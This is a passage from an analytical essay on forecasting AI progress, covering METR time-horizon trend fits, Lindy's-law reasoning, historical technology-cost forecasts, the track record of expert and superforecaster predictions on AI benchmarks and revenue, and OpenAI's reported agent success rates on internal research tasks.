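Raising the measured value by 5%, from 60 to 63, quadruples the ceiling from 945 to 3,969, and at 64 there is no ceiling. Real time horizons are uncertain by much more than 5%. METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR also argues that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth hasn't slowed. This is less convincing, since a logistic curve doesn't slow noticeably until it nears its turning point. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four growth curves fitted METR's results about equally well, including one with a ceiling. The three without a ceiling reached a horizon of one month, on average, between November 2027 and September 2028. The one with a ceiling almost never reached one month. So Ge and colleagues are right that the data can't rule out a plateau, but no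 one can work out from the data where it would be.

### What the next models showed

A forecast that dates the turning point can be tested against new models. The Foundation for American Innovation says that OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on the day the preprint appeared, and that this effectively debunked it. Testing the forecast requires measuring the models, and METR published a measurement of Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, three times the ceiling that the single logistic curve implies.

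Part of that gap arises because METR had switched to an expanded set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours. METR also found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Using other reasonable success curves lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Neither change alone brings the horizon down to six hours, but the lower end of METR's confidence interval is about five hours. The result is therefore strong but not quite conclusive evidence against the single logistic curve.

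The multiplied model is harder to test because its forecasts nearly match those of METR's exponential until July 2026. By then, the best models had passed 16 hours, above which METR's measurements are unreliable. However, the model's two parts can be checked separately, at least roughly.

The model's claim about base ability looked right for a while because, as Mowshowitz notes, pretraining at OpenAI improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining progress then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. A logistic curve can't speed up again like this once it has passed its inflection point.

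The new pace of pretraining may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. If so, the earlier plateau was a delay rather than a limit, but some of the drop comes from a backlog that OpenAI can clear only once, which is a good reason not to extend the steep line very far.

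There is no separate measure of reasoning ability, so nobody can check directly whether it passed a turning point in June 2026. If it had, with base ability already flat, overall progress should have been slowing by the autumn. METR's assessment of Anthropic found a speed-up instead, though it covers only one company and mostly tasks that are easy to check.

A better way to compare curves is to fit them to early data and test them on later data. Epoch AI did this with eight curves, on a scale where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. On three of its four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. This supports the idea that reasoning acted as a separate technology. But none of the eight curves had a ceiling, so the test couldn't have detected a plateau.

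### How long an unexplained trend should last

When nobody understands a trend well enough to say when it will end, a forecaster still needs a default. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander suggests expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule known as Lindy's law. He gives the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and another that last erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt in the next hour.

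Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22%. To derive this, assume that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. Call its present age *t*, and let *u* be the fraction of its life that has already passed, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend's whole life is then *t*/*u*. It will last at least *s* more years if *t*/*u* is at least *t* + *s*, which means that *u* is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). Since *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1,

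chance of lasting at least *s* more years = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

With *t* = 7 and *s* = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of ending sooner. The chance of lasting another seven years is exactly one half. (Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula allows for a few extremely long-lived trends.)

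The forecast depends heavily on when the trend started. Under his rule, Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024.

| Trend | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizons since GPT-2 (February 2019) | 7.8 years | 20% |
| Faster growth in the Epoch index (since April 2024) | 2.7 years | 43% |
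| Faster growth in time horizons (since October 2024) | 2.2 years | 48% |

This rule implies that the long-run trend will probably last another two years, but that the faster recent pace has close to an even chance of lasting that long. A trend can also end by speeding up again, because the rule covers any change in its shape.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start paying attention to a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. One way to allow for this is to raise *t*/(*t* + *s*) to a power. Squaring it gives a 40% chance that the seven-year trend ends within two years, and taking the square root gives 12%. We have no data on AI for choosing the right power, so the 22% is best read as "unlikely, but far from impossible".

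Alexander recommends the rule only for someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend. Anyone who knows of a particular limit should use that knowledge instead.

### Solar panels and aircraft

Solar power is a well-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too soon. According to Alexander, who credits A.E. Hoekstra with collecting the forecasts, the World Energy Outlook kept predicting that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing or even fall slightly, but each year deployment kept growing at the same rate. (Alexander attributes these forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but the International Energy Agency publishes the Outlook.) The United Nations similarly kept forecasting that falling birth rates would flatten in countries where they continued to fall.

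These forecasters were right that the trends had to change eventually. Their mistake resembles the trend damping that researchers find in experiments, and they kept making it after several years of contrary results.

The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers and then turbojets, with each new type taking over when the last reached its limit. The record then levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander thinks it stopped because the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a better one. Alexander also thinks a good engineer could have worked out that engine's top speed, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next type. Ge and colleagues describe the same danger for AI, where progress continues through a series of S-curves until no new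 one arrives.

Alexander picked the solar and birth-rate cases as examples of famous mistakes, so they can't show how often forecasts of flattening are wrong. Estimating that rate requires a set of technologies that nobody selected to support an argument.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts against the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. For every possible past date, they took only the previous six years of costs, assumed that the average rate of change over those years would continue, and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

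Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there was much less data. Assuming that a trend would continue therefore did not systematically overestimate progress for about the first decade.

This record looks better than it should because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster during that period could not have known which technologies to leave out.

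Farmer and Lafond also worked out how quickly the errors should grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never fade. If a forecaster estimates the rate from *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is

Ξ(*τ*) = (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The error here is in units of the typical yearly shock, *K*. The *τ* term in the brackets comes from the new shocks that build up each year. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from getting the rate slightly wrong, which matters more in longer forecasts and less when the forecaster has more history. The fraction in front accounts for estimating *K* from a short record.

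As an AI example, suppose a quantity has doubled every seven months for seven years and *K* is 0.4, so that in a typical year it grows by a factor of between 2.2 and 4.9. The typical error is then a factor of e^(0.4√Ξ) in either direction.

| Years ahead | Forecast growth | Typical error | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×3.3 | ×1.7 | ×1.9 to ×5.5 |
| 2 | ×11 | ×2.2 | ×4.9 to ×24 |
| 5 | ×380 | ×4.2 | ×90 to ×1,600 |
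| 10 | ×145,000 | ×11 | ×13,000 to ×1.6 million |

These ranges are probably too narrow. In the real data, squared errors were about twice what the formula gives, because fast years tend to follow fast years, and slow years slow ones. Doubling the squared error raises the five-year figure from a factor of 4.2 to 7.6. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable, and a horizon that doubles every seven months is improving faster than any of their 53 technologies. Their data are also all costs or prices, whereas a time horizon is an estimate from test results.

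Farmer and Lafond forecast solar panel prices with a formula corrected for runs of years in which prices fall faster or slower than usual. Modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. The corrected formula gives a median price of about $0.15 in 2030, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Under this method, then, a trend can stall or reverse, but this is unlikely.

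*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extending a technology's cost trend over time with using Wright's law, which predicts cost from how much of the technology people have produced so far. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it includes a plausible cause of progress, and when one method went badly wrong, the other usually did too. A forecaster therefore needs more than a plausible cause to justify abandoning a trend, though the airspeed record suggests that a specific limit can be enough.

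### How to test a predicted limit

Anyone who expects AI progress to flatten can make the prediction testable by naming what will limit progress, estimating when, and saying in advance what result would show that the limit has taken effect.

One possible limit is the computing power that companies use to train reasoning. They used very little at first, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that reasoning's share of all training rises from 1% to 50%. Computing power for reasoning has then grown 50-fold on top of any growth in the total, but its share can only double once more. The limit therefore takes effect when reasoning takes up about half of training, which companies can see in their own accounts. It would slow the trend to whatever rate growth in the total can support, perhaps close to the old doubling time of seven months,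 but it would not explain a complete halt.

According to Alexander, forecasters who study the details think companies can keep scaling up AI at the present rate for another few years by building more data centres. If investors cut funding sooner, cancelled construction projects would probably be visible before any effect on benchmark results. The claim that "AI will run out of training data" is less useful as it stands, because it has no date and researchers have repeatedly found new ways to generate data.

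A prediction should also specify what will flatten. Naam points to records of real work inside AI companies, where models reach an 80% success rate only on short tasks, which take a person about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's figure, which Naam adjusted upwards to allow for faulty tasks, also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Progress could slow on messy work like this while continuing on benchmarks, so a new high score on a benchmark would not refute a prediction that progress on real work will slow.

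The test also needs enough time. METR's confidence intervals have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. If the errors in two such estimates are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. A horizon that doubles every seven months takes ten months to grow that much, and one that doubles every 129 days takes six months. METR says that errors are partly shared between models, which shortens the wait somewhat. Still, one disappointing model, or a few months without progress, is very weak evidence of a plateau. Testing a plateau predicted in December 2026 would require comparing that month's best model with the best one in the autumn of 2027, using tasks much longer than METR's current ones.

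## Checking the record of past AI forecasts

Since 2021, forecasters have made many numerical predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check whether people underestimate its progress. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores. Their record on sales, jobs and self-driving cars is more mixed, and a few well-known experts expected far too much.

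### Forecasts for 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to graduate level. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and whether it could classify pictures altered to fool it.

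*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than expected, but performance on the altered pictures improved more slowly than expected.

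The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. The 50.3% score came from a model called Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecasts came due. Had it appeared a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as an overestimate. The forecast would still have been far too low for the following day, but a single release can change how accurate a forecast for a specific date looks.

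Steinhardt considered whether these forecasters were careless. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have made some of their ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, and that forecast had no such limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than 50.3%, which AI reached in 2022.

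Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares the results with his median for each benchmark, and reports that the MATH score was slightly below it, at 69.6%, and the MMLU score somewhat above it. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

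### The 2022 tournament

A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments on general questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI achieved.

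| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, but four surprises are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, since better language models helped with all four. But however closely they were linked, the chance of all four could not exceed that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The evidence that forecasters expected too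 little progress is therefore strong for the superforecasters and weaker for the experts.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from what each knew about AI performance at the time. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the same time. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva before they answered. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts.

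The tournament's participants overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A habit of expecting every trend to flatten would not explain why participants overestimated progress in these technologies but underestimated it in AI.

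### How researchers' dates moved

Katja Grace and colleagues run the largest surveys of AI researchers. They ask when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answer was 2061. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but in the 2023 survey it dropped by 13 years, to 2047.

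Forecasters' revisions give some evidence of how well they forecast, even though nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet. If forecasters made full use of what they knew, nobody should be able to predict which way they would revise next. One jump after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is consistent with their having done so, but many revisions in the same direction would suggest they were adjusting too slowly.

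The expert date of 2045 that Meikle compared with the public's came from *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom from about 2013 with 170 respondents. Researchers gave a similar date ten years later, but they were predicting when machines would beat people at everything, which is harder than matching a typical person in most professions, the milestone in the earlier survey.

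The wording of a question can change a forecast more than a year of news does. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, even though machines that could do that should be able to do every job. Quoting only one of these dates as the experts' view leaves out most of the uncertainty.

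In the newest of these surveys, from December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these famous problems. OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

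### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its followers to predict how AI would progress that year. The 421 participants were far from typical of the public. Half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, where it had raised the record.

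| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
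| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the benchmarks. It was too low on two others and too high on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters thought scores would climb quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. So people can predict benchmark scores well a year ahead, at least if they follow the field closely and expect fast progress. On Cybench, the benchmark they predicted least accurately, some forecasters reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

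Forecasters underestimated revenue the most, partly because they started from an outdated figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, faster than even this optimistic group expected.

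Forecasters also underestimated AI progress on one of OpenAI's own measures of danger. They gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many of them correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat, but wrongly doubted that models would give meaningful help to people with only basic training, which was also enough for a high rating.

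### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the report points out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had between them already solved three different problems. The jump in what AI could do was therefore smaller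 than it looked, but AI still reached the score forecast for the end of 2030 within weeks.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon has a similar history. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

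In these forecasts, the typical panellist had a dynamic model of AI but used an old rate of improvement. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days left in the year takes 1.18 doublings, or one every 216 days, which is almost exactly METR's original seven-month rate. With the newer doubling time of 129 days, the same starting point gives 5.9 hours. Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

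Todd makes the same point about his own mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

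Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025, but her forecasts for 2026 went out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she recalls that her mid-January forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year already looked clearly too low by early March. She also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the summer she decided that this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the case less clear.

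### The Navier–Stokes forecasts

Mathematics produced the biggest surprises, but the forecasts are harder to score than they appear. At one point, the median date on Metaculus for anyone to solve the next Millennium Prize problem was July 2030, with a range from March 2028 to June 2035. The median date for disproving the Navier–Stokes conjecture, which holds that the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, was 2081.

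OpenAI had some groups of AI agents try to prove the conjecture and others try to disprove it, and published a disproof in September 2026. That was before the start of the Metaculus range for any Millennium problem, and about 55 years before the median forecast for this one, 2081. However, only 12 people had contributed to the 2081 forecast. According to Quanta Magazine, a series of results, including one from 2013 and one from 2019, had already led mathematicians to think the equations might break down, so a specialist might have given an earlier date.

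The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 at about 20%. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so only a solution published by the end of 2025 could count by the end of 2027.

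His 2% will therefore almost certainly turn out to be a good forecast, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. For the same reason, the panel's 20% for 2030 was really the chance of a solution by about the end of 2028, followed by prompt acceptance. That estimate was still too low, but treating it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability in 2030 exaggerates the error.

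Mayland gave the most weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland was unsure how far to trust a chief executive on this, and thought other panellists might not have seen the statement. A different company solved one about 20 months after his statement, which made Hassabis's estimate more accurate than any of the medians.

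### Radiologists, self-driving cars and AI 2027

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still want radiologists, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the field.

Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. There was already some evidence for the narrower claim in 2016, when, according to Meikle, a Google system detected diabetic eye disease in scans as well as highly trained ophthalmologists. But advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if machines will replace the whole job, and success at reading one kind of scan is weak evidence that they will.

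Stuart Russell expected self-driving cars to cover 90% of American miles by 2025 or 2030, far sooner than the public's median of 2055. The first date has passed, and ride-hailing data suggest that the second is much too early. According to Mayland's interview, driverless cars made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland assumed that it would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure would be a share of ride-hailing trips only, and private cars cover most of the country's miles.

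*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Some of its early predictions were too high and some were too low. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of that year was 80.9%. It predicted 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, and agents were at 72.6% by December. According to Todd, the scenario's forecast was that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

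Todd cites a 2026 update in which the AI 2027 team found that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, an event the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about the end of June 2027 and February 2028. The scenario's main predictions have not come due, and they are much bolder than a forecast of a benchmark score. The team also chose 2027 as its mode, the single most likely year, and its members' medians were later. According to Epoch AI, team member Eli Lifland at one point had a median of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

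*AI 2027* has been somewhat too fast overall, but more accurate than most forecasts that people considered sober. Someone who used it in 2025 to plan for the following 18 months would have expected events about two to five months too early.

### Do benchmark scores come early and real-world use late?

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Much of the record fits this view. AI progress on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and the Navier–Stokes problem came earlier than forecast, while driverless cars and the end of radiology are behind forecast.

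Businesses and individuals, however, have bought and used AI faster than forecasters expected. Revenue was nearly double the 2025 forecast, even though that forecast came from a group that expected very fast progress. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

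Forecasts about the wider economy have been roughly right so far. Todd says he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there haven't been any. But public concern about technology grew much less than the 2025 forecasters expected.

The record better fits a narrower pattern, in which progress came later than forecast when it required AI to take over a whole job or equipment to spread through the physical world. Hydrogen and carbon capture, which don't involve AI, also arrived later than forecast, so the delays may have more to do with physical rollouts than with AI. Software that people can buy online and start using the same day has spread faster than forecast.

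The comparison is also uneven, because the results that came earlier than forecast were mostly measured against the median of many forecasters, while those that came later were measured against individual experts' predictions. If the only recorded forecast for self-driving cars were the public's median of 2055, the cars would not be considered late. A fair test would need the same people to forecast both test scores and real-world use, as the 421 forecasters did for 2025. Their forecasts fell furthest below the outcome on revenue.

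### Which forecasts people write and remember

Benchmark builders choose tasks that current AI fails, because a test it already passes can't measure progress. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. A record score also can't fall. With the record at 6.9% and a forecast of 12.7%, the result could be at most 5.8 points below the forecast but as much as 87 points above it. Large misses on a new benchmark will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias.

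This asymmetry doesn't justify the low probabilities that forecasters gave to high scores. A forecaster who knows that scores on a new benchmark could jump can give a high score a reasonable chance. One reader of Steinhardt's first report suggested checking how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release, citing LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who knew of a few such cases would not have treated a score of 50% on MATH as very unlikely.

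Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates look more common than they are. If someone predicts that AI will reach 30% on a test by December, a score of 40% in May shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd scored some forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, and Cotra scored hers five months early. Both found mostly underestimates. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, which he thinks may be too high, was still unresolved.

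There are also fewer separate surprises than it seems. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and Navier–Stokes are all mathematics, where a computer or an answer key can often check the work. Forecasters misjudged one fast-moving area several times, which is much weaker evidence about other areas, such as robots or customer service.

People remember forecasts that were badly wrong, in either direction, better than accurate ones. Those who think AI is overhyped often repeat Hinton's remark because it was confident and wrong. The 2.3% chance given to an AI winning Olympiad gold is just as popular with those who think others underestimate the pace of AI progress. Hardly anyone quotes the 2025 forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, which was off by less than a point. Forecasting exercises that publish every question and answer are therefore better evidence than any collection of quotations, even one that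 includes errors in both directions.

### Whose forecasts did best

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI. Steinhardt ranked forecasters on two AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and placed Metaculus and himself at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. That ranking depends on only those two benchmarks, and because the tournament had asked about 2024, he had to judge its forecasts against Metaculus's expectations at the time rather than actual results.

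Superforecasters may have since caught up with the experts. In spring 2026, their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

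For the AGI dates, the panel was asked to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed, assuming they ever would. Forecasting colleagues' future opinions is a different task from forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after describing a similar result as a direct estimate of how likely rapid progress was.

In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely disasters, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. On the AI questions alone, assuming no change would have worked terribly, since it would have meant predicting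 that scores on the MATH benchmark would stay at about 7%.

Extending a trend also requires enough past results to show one. When Steinhardt's forecasters started, there were only a couple of results on MATH, and no line through them would have predicted Minerva's score. By 2025 there was much more data, and people who extended recent trends did well on most benchmarks. Their remaining errors came largely from starting with an old figure, as with revenue, or from using an old rate, as with METR's horizons.

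Company leaders were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. This rough rule comes from one 18-month period of unusually fast progress, so it may not work for forecasts five or ten years ahead, like Hinton's and Russell's.

Short-term accuracy is also little help in judging who is right in the long run. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100. Among the 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later.

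In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its benchmark of real forecasting questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The objection is fair, because the 2024 scores can't show how well people would do on this year's questions, especially with help from AI.

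## Moving from a forecast of capability to a forecast of effects

In spring 2025 the best AI systems succeeded at least half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people were still writing their own emails, when most emails take less than an hour. The commentator Richard Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are across the economy.

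AI's economic effects depend on more than its benchmark scores. AI also has to succeed reliably on real work, people have to adopt it, and that work has to be a large enough share of all work to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI succeeds at 40% of the assignments in one kind of work, 20% of firms use it for that work, and the work takes up 10% of all working hours. AI would then do 0.8% of all work. Someone who had correctly predicted the benchmark scores might have expected far more. But if all three figures doubled, AI's share would rise eightfold, to 6.4%, so a small effect today doesn't rule out a large one soon.

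### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence on real work comes from AI companies' own records. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write inference code, the software that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories, ranging from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

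According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if staff gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of the assignments, the agents' overall success rate could rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement at either task.

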